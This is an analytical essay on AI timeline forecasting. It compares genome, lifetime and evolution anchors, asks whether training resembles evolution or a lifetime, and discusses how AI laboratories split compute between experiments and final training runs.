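| An adult's synapses | The model's temporary internal state | The trained weights |
| Evolution | One training run with many episodes | Engineers writing code and trying out settings |

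Byrnes treats a human lifetime as the analogue of a machine learning training run because, in both cases, nearly all the information enters during the run. In the human case, a small number of inherited settings govern one run of about a billion seconds. Byrnes would accept the genome anchor if people learned nothing after birth. The complexity of an adult mind would then come entirely from the genome, and a search for a mind would be a search over models of that complexity.

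Byrnes's mapping leaves out instincts, and the genome anchor's mapping leaves out most of what people learn. Byrnes thinks the truth lies between the two, but much closer to his own mapping. Zador, who thinks animals inherit much of their useful wiring, would put it closer to the middle.

Both mappings may miss information that lies outside the DNA, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it and, in mammals, a womb. The same kind of womb can carry every genetic variant in a species, which suggests that the DNA holds what makes individuals differ, but all wombs could still share a large amount of information. Code likewise needs a compiler and a chip, which neither mapping counts.

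### Could internal state play the part of synapses?

The best defence of the genome anchor is to compare the genome to the weights of a recurrent network, such as an RL² agent. The weights stay fixed while the network learns through changes in its activity.

Byrnes objects that networks usually have more weights than activity values, while the brain has far more synapses than the genome has letters. In a recurrent network with 1,000 neurons, the inherited part (the weights) can be 1,000 times the size of the learned part (the activity). In people, the learned part is at least 130,000 times the size of the inherited part. To match that ratio, a network would need a small set of parameters, reused many times, and a very large memory.

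Transformers have changed this count, because they store intermediate results for every token they have read, in what is called the KV cache. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave figures for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Its cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the cache would be larger than the weights after about 440,000 tokens. Some models now accept a million tokens, and a cache growing at this rate would then take up 320 gigabytes.

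However, the cache's raw size exaggerates how much the model has learned from the text. The model computes the cache from the text and its own weights, and each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens add at most about 2 megabytes of new information. Patel calculated that the cache stores 35 million times as much per token as the weights, which hold 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. Using the 17-bit limit instead of the cache's size reduces that ratio to at most about 240.

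The table below applies both mappings to a model of this size that can read a million tokens. It assumes that the training code fills one megabyte, or about 20,000 lines, and that a subjective second is the time it takes to process 3.5 words.

| | People | Genome anchor's mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the outer loop | 0.75 GB (genome) | 140 GB (weights) | 0.001 GB (code) |
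| Set by the inner loop | 100,000 GB or more (synapses) | 320 GB (cache) | 140 GB (weights) |
| Inner part divided by outer part | at least 130,000 | about 2 | 140,000 |
| Length of the inner loop, in subjective seconds | 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹² |

Byrnes's mapping comes much closer on the ratio, although counting the software libraries the code relies on would lower that ratio. Neither mapping gives the right length for a life. Reading a million tokens continuously takes about two and a half days, which is nearly 5,000 times too short, and reading the full training run would take about 100,000 years, roughly 3,000 times too long.

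### Do engineers do the work of evolution?

In Byrnes's mapping, engineers take the place of evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* calls this "intelligent design, not evolution". Byrnes wrote the post in 2021 to argue against a specific forecast with three parts:

- An automated outer search finds an inner algorithm.
- The search does most of the design work, so people don't know why the inner algorithm succeeds.
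- The inner algorithm is the finished AI and can build up new knowledge without the outer search.

Byrnes expects general AI to arrive with at most two of these.

One reason is that inventors who copied bird flight studied wings and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding generations of them. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes argues that automated design works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run.

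Long runs also limit how much information an outer loop can gather. If a laboratory could run ten month-long tests at once, it would get 120 results a year, or at most 120 bits if each result showed only whether a change helped. The genome holds up to six billion bits. Byrnes concludes that an outer loop around such long runs could tune a few settings in a human-written design but could not invent the design.

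Commenters on the post pointed to automated searches that had found learning rules, including one by Co-Reyes and Miao that rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all the code around the rule and had made sure the search could reach the known answer. The result was also a short formula that its discoverers could explain.

That reply is weaker against DiscoRL, which appeared four years later and whose learning rule people can't read. DiscoRL also isn't limited to one bit per test, because its meta-gradient indicates how every weight in the rule should change. Still, people chose the agents' architecture, the kinds of output they produce, and the use of gradient descent to train them. Nobody has shown that the same approach can produce a better way to train a language model.

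Byrnes also expects a learner found by automated search to run slowly. If the learner needs a memory, for example, it may have to imitate one by multiplying matrices, whereas a programmer would use the chip's own memory. Byrnes thinks this could slow the learner by orders of magnitude. One commenter expected much less than a tenfold slowdown, because engineers can choose an architecture that suits the chip and let the search work within it.

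Engineering does resemble evolution in that it selects among variants. Another commenter suggested adding a row to Byrnes's comparison in which pieces of code compete for users and researchers' attention, and the better ones spread. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a similar account of why some networks generalise well. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that gradient descent only finds a solution to the problems it was trained on, and that researchers try one design after another until one also works on new problems.

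But engineers can also reason about why a design failed, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and learn from small experiments. OpenAI seems to have trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after choosing its settings from smaller runs. Evolution had to test every genome with a complete life. So even if engineers select among designs much as evolution does, they need far fewer full-length runs (Byrnes guessed between 10 and 100).

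Both sides of this dispute can use Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that improve with more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Grimmer concludes that researchers should evolve optimizers instead of writing ones such as Adam by hand. Byrnes points out that every success in the essay is a learning algorithm that people wrote. The essay supports Grimmer only if searching for learning algorithms becomes efficient enough to outdo the people who write them, and the results for learned optimizers on large language models don't yet show that it has.

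### What does pretraining correspond to?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. Researchers disagree about which biological process pretraining resembles.

Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" in his interview with Patel. He argued that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have given it a good starting point, and pretraining is the practical way to give a model one. Patel objected that DNA is too small to hold the weights of a brain, so evolution must have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, and said that pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds circuits that can learn from a prompt and solve problems.

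Only the second part resembles what a genome passes on. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back because models rely on them too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". If that worked, what remained would be much closer to the genome anchor's small, general learner.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters. Models also start from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain regions already have connections to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning. He places learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. The lengths in the table above fit this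 view, since one stage of a language model's learning is thousands of times longer than a human life and the other is thousands of times shorter.

Both analogies fit, but neither fits very well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." Pretraining is meant to do the work of both evolution and childhood, but a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows less and understands what they know more deeply.

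Sutskever also thinks evolution may provide something that pretraining doesn't. He cites a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose a pair of socks. Sutskever infers that emotions help people judge how well things are going long before the final outcome, and that evolution built this in. One patient is weak evidence, but the idea fits Byrnes's account, in which innate brain circuits supply the rewards and the rest of the brain learns. It also suggests that the code in Byrnes's mapping has to include a good reward function as well as a learning rule.

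Sutton thinks nothing in nature is a good analogue for a language model. He argues that a baby has to learn to move its muscles by trying things and seeing what happens, because no one shows it how. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote, which Sutton told Patel "will never be available during its normal life". Patel replied that people do imitate each other, as when Arctic hunters learn to catch seals by watching their elders because no one could work out every step alone. Sutton accepted this but considers imitation a small addition to trial and error.

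Sutton's argument counts against calling pretraining a lifetime, but not against Byrnes's mapping as a whole. Byrnes compares the role of the genome to that of the training code, and this comparison would fit a machine that learned from its own experience even better, since such a machine would have no separate training stage.

### Sample efficiency fits both mappings

Grimmer assumes that people take in about 20,000 words a day, which comes to about 146 million words by age 20. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 are about 11 trillion words, or 77,000 times as many.

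The gap in training data is compatible with either mapping, but the two explain it differently. If a training run is a lifetime, as Byrnes proposes, gradient descent on text is a much worse learning algorithm than the brain's, at least for language. If a training run is evolution, the amount of data is unsurprising, and the fair comparison is between a child and a trained model that is learning from its prompt. Amodei gave Patel an example of learning from a prompt. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, a model can continue the pattern, roughly as a fitted line would.

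A calculation by Grimmer seems to favour the second explanation. A chain of parents and children stretching back 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words, and GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. Grimmer calls this match remarkable, but it is probably a coincidence. With 25 years to a generation, the chain has about 4,000 links, and natural selection acts at each one only through how many children survive, not through the words they hear. GPT-3 received a correction after every token. The calculation also follows a single line of descent, although selection acted on a whole population.

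Sutskever's comparison of old and recent skills is more informative. People learn to move and see very efficiently, but their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could have supplied most of the ability. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People also learn those well from little data, and Sutskever told Patel that this is probably because they have a better learning algorithm than current models do. Sutskever also mentioned that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but conceded that evolution might explain this, because driving relies heavily on vision.

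Evolution might still have helped indirectly, if people reuse older abilities such as language and planning when they do mathematics. Even if Sutskever is right, the argument concerns only what the genome contains. It suggests that people inherit an excellent way of learning, but it doesn't show whether developers will write one by hand or, as the genome anchor assumes, find one with an outer loop that runs for billions of subjective years.

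### Learning after training

The strongest evidence would come from how models learn during deployment. Byrnes's mapping treats deployment as the rest of a life, so a model that worked like a person would keep changing its weights. If the weights are instead a genome, as in the genome anchor's mapping, they should stay fixed while the model learns in its internal state.

Today's models look more like the second case. Sutton, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), complains that a language model's weights never change while it is talking to people. But Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, notes that the coding company Cursor updates some of its models using data from its users. Each update combines data from many people, so a user can't teach the model something just for themselves.

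Updating a model from one person's experience is much harder, because training on new examples overwrites what the weights already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights would hardly change when the model is trained on something new. They also propose continually adding units with random weights, so that the network always has fresh units to learn with. A developer couldn't just add this to an existing model, because the step sizes have to develop during training.

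Sutton and Javed's method resembles Miconi's networks, in which evolution set how much experience could alter each connection. It needs a step size for every weight, but a genome is far too small to hold one for every synapse. If the brain does anything similar, it must therefore use a more compact rule. Sutton and Javed haven't yet shown that their method works in a large language model.

The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and let the model read more. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and described learning from them as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. An agent that reads all of a company's code may pick up what would take a new programmer six months to learn. Amodei considered longer contexts an engineering problem and thought models might need nothing more to transform the economy. Even so, Anthropic was working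 on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years.

Patel replied that code is an unusually complete record of what a programmer needs to know. On tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript, he found that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and never improved, whereas a human editor got better over several months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that such improvement requires a separate ability and suggests that better memory tools could produce much of it.

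Byrnes had anticipated this disagreement. Someone who starts repairing bicycles gradually learns thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to ride with one. Byrnes argues that a person can use all of them only because the brain stores each one where it will come to mind when needed. A model's notes and temporary activity aren't organised this way, so they become harder to use as they grow. They also leave old mistakes in the weights, so a correction in the prompt has to counteract them.

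A commenter saw no reason why a model couldn't use external memory or a very large internal state, with developers occasionally retraining the weights. Another found it odd that a model might learn English in its weights and French in its state, and so store two similar skills in completely different ways. But people may do something similar. Byrnes describes the hippocampus as a small store that memorises events quickly and replays them, so that the information gradually reaches the cortex. If this is right, a brain partly fits both mappings, as would a model that regularly moved information from its context to its weights.

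The better analogy would then depend on the rule that makes those changes. If developers continue with the gradient descent they used for pretraining, all of a model's learning belongs to one process, and the run looks like a lifetime. If pretraining produces a new learning rule that takes over afterwards, pretraining looks more like evolution. One commenter on Byrnes's post expected a new learning rule to take over, and named continued gradient descent as the outcome most likely to make Byrnes right.

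### Which observations would settle it?

Learning from a prompt doesn't show which analogue is better, although it may seem to support the genome anchor. Byrnes compares it to what a brain does without changing its synapses. Someone who has never seen a hat made of bananas would understand one at once by combining what they know about hats and bananas. On this account, a prompt helps a model use its knowledge in new ways, but a person can't learn linear algebra this way, because too many of its ideas build on other new ones. A fair test would therefore give a model with fixed weights a long subject it had never seen, in which each chapter relied on the last.

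Other observations would favour one mapping:

| Observation | Mapping it favours | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A network with under a billion parameters and little stored knowledge learns unfamiliar skills as fast as people | Genome anchor | DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, but only within one simulated world |
| An automated search over whole learning runs finds the rule that trains a leading model | Genome anchor | DiscoRL, but only for games |
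| A deployed model keeps learning for months, using the rule that trained it | Byrnes's | Cursor's batch updates, which are a limited version |
| Models become good at long tasks after training mainly on short ones | Byrnes's | Software tasks of up to 27 hours, but outsiders don't know how long the training tasks were |

The last row is probably the most informative, because the genome anchor's estimate is large as a result of training episodes that last for years. If a model that learns short tasks needs almost no extra training to do long ones, an outer loop doesn't need such episodes. Reinforcement learning complicates the evidence, because it is the part of current training that most resembles the genome anchor's outer loop, with one score for each long episode. Sutskever told Patel that a model may now take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and that in the simplest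 version it learns nothing until then. Those episodes are still far shorter than the one to 32 years that Cotra assumed.

There is also an evolutionary argument that long-term competence doesn't follow automatically from competence at short tasks. If it did, evolution could have made mice or bees into general planners by enlarging their brains, which already handle short tasks well. It didn't, which suggests that long-term planning requires something extra. But larger brains use more energy, and many small animals don't live long enough to benefit from long plans. Byrnes adds that a good learning algorithm becomes generally intelligent only with suitable rewards, enough neurons and the right surroundings. Early humans had little reason to begin sharing ideas or listening to them, because each is of little use without the other. AI developers avoid this problem because they train models on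 text that already contains many ideas.

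## How should timeline estimates divide compute between search and training?

If the genome corresponds to trained weights, a developer's training run has to repeat some of evolution's search. If it corresponds to code, engineers do the searching, and the run only has to repeat a lifetime. In both cases the total computation is

$$\text{total} = N c + T.$$

Suppose a search runs *N* outer-loop trials, and a final run then uses computation *T* to produce the finished system. If each trial uses on average a fraction *f* of *T*, the total is *T*(1 + *Nf*), and the search uses as much computation as *Nf* final runs.

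Cotra's anchors include different parts of this total. The lifetime anchor starts from *T* alone, and the evolution anchor starts from the whole sum. The genome anchor treats the search as one long training run. The neural network anchors also count one run, but they measure the search for a good design in researchers' time, assuming it takes two to five years.

### Evolution as nearly pure search

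Cotra estimates evolution's computation by multiplying the time since the first nervous systems by the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed per second. Animals diverged from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of the animals were tiny, so Cotra takes a nematode worm as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, a figure based on the roughly 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans*. This gives

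$$10^{16} \text{ s} \times 10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s per animal} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Today's human brains would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, almost as much as the nematodes' 10²⁵, but there were far fewer people for nearly all of that period.

One human lifetime takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much, or 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it did most of its searching with trials much smaller than a human lifetime. A nematode that lives for two weeks performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP, so evolution's total corresponds to about 10³¹ nematode lives.

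Cotra thought that developers would probably need much less compute than evolution did. AlphaStar's training used about 10²³ FLOP, an amount evolution used in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Evolution also wasted computation because population size depends on how many animals the environment can feed, not on how many a search needs. Luck made survival a noisy measure of ability.

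Cotra nevertheless kept the median at 10⁴¹, partly to allow for computation the estimate leaves out, such as simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%, and reserved 10% for the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough.

### Criticisms of the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected other people's corrections and added two estimates of their own.

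| Approach | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Add a simulated environment (Nuño Sempere) | still about 10⁴¹ |
| Convert Earth's energy budget into computation (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Allow for selection effects (Erdil) | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom (the blogger Meandering moose) | 10⁶⁰ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's two upper bounds | 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ |

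The first objection is that brains evolved in a world, so a rerun would have to simulate that world too. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the compute needed to run the hardware for the video game Minecraft, or a detailed model of the atmosphere, throughout evolutionary history. This adds between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹, but it assumes that one simulated world can hold every animal. If each of the 10²¹ nematodes needed its own Minecraft-sized computer, the environments would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, far more than the brains. The result depends on how many animals can share a world and how much detail that world needs, and nobody knows either.

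Erdil estimated evolution's compute from the energy Earth receives instead of counting animals. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, so an energy budget implies a maximum amount of computation. Erdil reduced this maximum by about eleven orders of magnitude because real systems fall far short of the limit and most sunlight does no computing. Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵ as the evolution anchor, but that is Erdil's number, not Cotra's.

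Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a human brain, or a whole human body, uses per FLOP. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of Earth does, so the result should be an upper bound. Their best guesses are lower still, at 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers are hard to reproduce from the method they describe. A brain uses about 20 watts to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year would support about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP over a billion years, more than a million times their upper bound. In their spreadsheet, they presumably assume that only a tiny share of the energy went into computation, and their result depends mostly on that assumption. They are also doubtful about expressing evolution in FLOP, noting that published estimates for the brain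 alone range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

### Was Earth lucky?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in 2012. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere, so Earth's history can't show that 10⁴¹ FLOP is usually enough. If intelligence arose on one suitable planet in 10²⁰, a simple correction would multiply the estimate by 10²⁰.

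Erdil's correction is at most a factor of a million. It relies on the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which evolution has to pass about six "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available, and an expanding civilisation arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. It also relies on the AI researcher John Schulman's point that one long search is much better than many short ones. When *n* hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all in time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a search 2,000 times as long is therefore about 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed. For the same gain, the search would have to be about five million times as long with three steps, and only about 50 times as long with twelve.

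Other animals provide some evidence that the correction should be small. In slides published by the research institute MIRI, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately from a flatworm-like ancestor. Evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system therefore seems fairly easy. Shulman leaves open whether the step from there to human intelligence is hard, or whether the ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

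Erdil also argues that no correction may be needed. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, but the abilities that distinguish people appeared within the last 10 million years. This argument isn't decisive, because if human-level intelligence was the last hard step, any species able to ask the question would find that step in its recent past.

Even without a correction, the evolution anchor is far out of reach. According to the wiki page *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law. Going from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to the anchor's 10⁴¹ takes 60 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every two years.

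### Search by engineers

Byrnes guessed that engineers would need 10 to 100 full runs, but admitted that this range wasn't based on anything in particular. Under Byrnes's mapping, these runs are the search, and at 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime they total 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Another reader of Cotra's draft replied that this would make timelines much shorter. The total is only one or two orders of magnitude above the compute of a human lifetime, and Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%. Reading Cotra's charts by eye and keeping the other assumptions, the reader estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035. Cotra's median was about 2050.

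The weak part of this calculation is *T*. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is right only if the machine learns as efficiently as a person. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed far more experience than a person gets, and partly because the things people build tend to need 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, because a company that expected to transform the economy would have spent far more than the roughly $1 million that AlphaStar's training cost. This raised the median again, to 10²⁸ FLOP.

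Multiplying 10²⁸ by Byrnes's 10 to 100 runs gives 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. This partly counts the search twice, because one of Cotra's reasons for the increase was that researchers might need trial and error to build in what babies inherit. The choice of *T* changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of 10 for the number of runs.

Developers have also already used as much compute as Byrnes's guess implies. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes's low figure therefore applies only after someone has found a learning algorithm about as good as the brain's, and the 10 to 100 runs cover only the tuning.

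### Small trials

Trials don't have to be full-sized. With *T* = 10²⁴ FLOP, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Search (FLOP) | Total in final runs | Share spent on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ | nearly 100% |
| 100 full-sized trials | 10²⁶ | 101 | 99% |
| 10 full-sized trials | 10²⁵ | 11 | 91% |
| 100 trials at 1% of full size | 10²⁴ | 2 | 50% |

A search of 100 trials, each using 1% of the compute of the full training run, only doubles total compute. Celo2 is an extreme example of a small search whose result transfers, since it took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train and then worked on much larger models.

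This works only if a small trial predicts results at full size. Researchers make this prediction using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's error and the size of the model, its data or its training computation. Typically, the part of the error that training can remove falls by about the same percentage each time the computation doubles.

Suppose design A's error falls by 3.4% with each doubling and design B's by 4.7%, but B's error is 5% higher than A's in a trial at 1% of full size. A researcher who tests only at that size will choose A. B overtakes A at about 11% of full size, and at full size B's error is about 4% lower. A second trial of each design, at 4% of full size, would show that B's disadvantage had shrunk to about 2%. Testing all 100 designs at both sizes would use as much compute as five full-size training runs. Running the second trial only on the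 ten best designs would reduce the total to 1.4 runs.

Settings such as the learning rate need a different method, because the best value changes with the size of the model. Adam changes every weight by about the same amount at each step, so the output of a layer with twice as many inputs changes about twice as much. A learning rate that suits a small model can therefore make a large one unstable. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to rescale each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that the best setting stays about the same as layers get wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the result to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning used 7% as much computation as the training, so *Nf* was 0.07.

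Small trials give misleading results when the best choice depends on model size, as it did with ELO and VeLO, or on run length, as it does with the learning rate. Small models may also lack an ability that larger ones have, which Cotra thought might explain why meta-learning had produced so little by 2020. If the aim is a model that learns a skill over subjective months, a trial lasting a few subjective minutes can't measure success directly, so researchers have to hope that some shorter test predicts it.

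### How laboratories divide their compute

AI companies' spending gives a rough measure of *Nf* in practice. Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) found that final training runs took less than half of R&D compute spending at the three companies they compared. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

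| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The OpenAI estimate combines press reports with guesses about individual models. Reporters had seen investor documents that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give about $390 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which is still about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.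 The conclusion that final runs took the smaller part therefore doesn't depend on the exact guesses.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what others have found to work. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it. Three companies are too few to test the idea.

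These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are different because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long, carefully prepared run does. If final runs use 30% of the chips' capacity and experiments use 15%, then final runs that get 10% of the money account for 18% of the FLOP. The remaining spending isn't all search, either. Synthetic data goes into the final model, so some of the computation that generates it belongs in *T*.

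Counting only final runs can also misrepresent progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

More recent data cover total compute but don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, which would put R&D at about half of the total, compared with nearly three-quarters in 2024. Most of the rest goes to running models for users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster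 who starts from a company's total compute therefore has to reduce it twice, first to the R&D share and then to the final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, this reduces $6.8 billion of compute to about $0.5 billion.

### Algorithmic progress is what the search produces

Experiments are useful because they make later training runs more efficient. Forecasters call this efficiency gain algorithmic progress and multiply it by the growth in real computation to get the growth in effective compute. If a company uses ten times as much computation for a run and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute is 30 times as large.

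Cotra's forecast treated algorithmic progress as a steady trend and did not count the compute used to achieve it. That is reasonable as long as the forecaster compares the requirement with the size of final training runs, because the search has already lowered the requirement by then. Adding the search compute to the requirement would be a mistake. The same mistake is possible with the evolution and genome anchors, which already include a search for a learning algorithm. If researchers find that algorithm themselves, the training run no longer has to.

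Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, which traces most of the forecast's error to the rate of algorithmic progress, uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Real compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The forecast for real compute is derived from the other two rows. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute. The rest comes from real compute, partly because the forecast left out the trend towards longer training runs. Over six years, the difference between growing 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

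Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because nobody could directly optimise methods for a transformative model that didn't yet exist. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that measured progress is slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones. Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least research time of the model's four main components.

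When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The choice of biological anchor hardly affects the forecast, so the outer loop's rate of return mattered far more to the timeline.

That return may itself depend on compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised the anchors, arguing that new paradigms drive progress. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Shulman's reply that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute soon after it becomes available. If so, a forecast can't treat hardware and algorithms as separate trends, because a slowdown in chip purchases would later slow algorithmic progress too.

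A simple model shows how a company should divide its compute if search makes training more efficient. Let *B* be the budget and *s* the share for search, and suppose that efficiency grows as search compute to the power β. The effective compute of the final run is then

$$E = (1-s)B \times k\,(sB)^{\beta},$$

where *k* is a constant. *E* is largest when *s* = β/(1 + β). With β = 1, doubling the search doubles efficiency, and the company should spend half its budget on search. Spending 90% would make sense only if β were 9, which would mean that doubling the search makes training 512 times as efficient.

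No company gets a return like that, so OpenAI can't have been choosing its split to improve a single model. It probably spent so much on search because a better algorithm improves every later model, while a final run improves only one. Part of the other 90% was also spent for reasons other than efficiency. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat the observed split as what one transformative model requires. A company in a hurry, or one with no plans for a successor, could move much of its search budget into the final run. If OpenAI had spent all $5 billion of its 2024 R&D compute on final runs, those runs would have been about ten times as large.

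### Would AI researchers change the split?

AI agents that propose and run experiments add computation to each trial, so the total becomes *N*(*c* + *a*) + *T*, where *a* is the computation the agent uses per trial. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in October 2026. That growth can't last long, because usage that starts at 1% of a budget and doubles monthly exceeds the whole budget after seven months.

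AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company with automated research will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. On those numbers, *a* is between a seventh and two-sevenths of *c*, and experiments remain the main use of compute. No company has reported such a split.

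In the model above, the effect of agents depends on what they improve. If they make every unit of search compute more productive by the same factor, for example by avoiding pointless experiments, *k* rises but β doesn't, so algorithmic progress speeds up and the best split stays the same. If they find new ideas where people would have run out, β rises, and a company should move compute from final runs to search. Raising β from 1 to 2 would increase the best share for search from 50% to 67%.

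The evidence so far doesn't establish either effect. The agents in Epoch AI's test spent some of their compute on nearly identical runs, which lowers *k*. Meanwhile, companies have been betting on large gains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

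A forecaster could look for agents' effect on the search in the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which was about threefold before agents did much of the research. If that gain rises while the compute spent on experiments grows at its usual rate, agents are making the search more productive. If it stays at threefold while companies spend a growing share of their compute on agents and experiments, each improvement is taking more compute to find than before.
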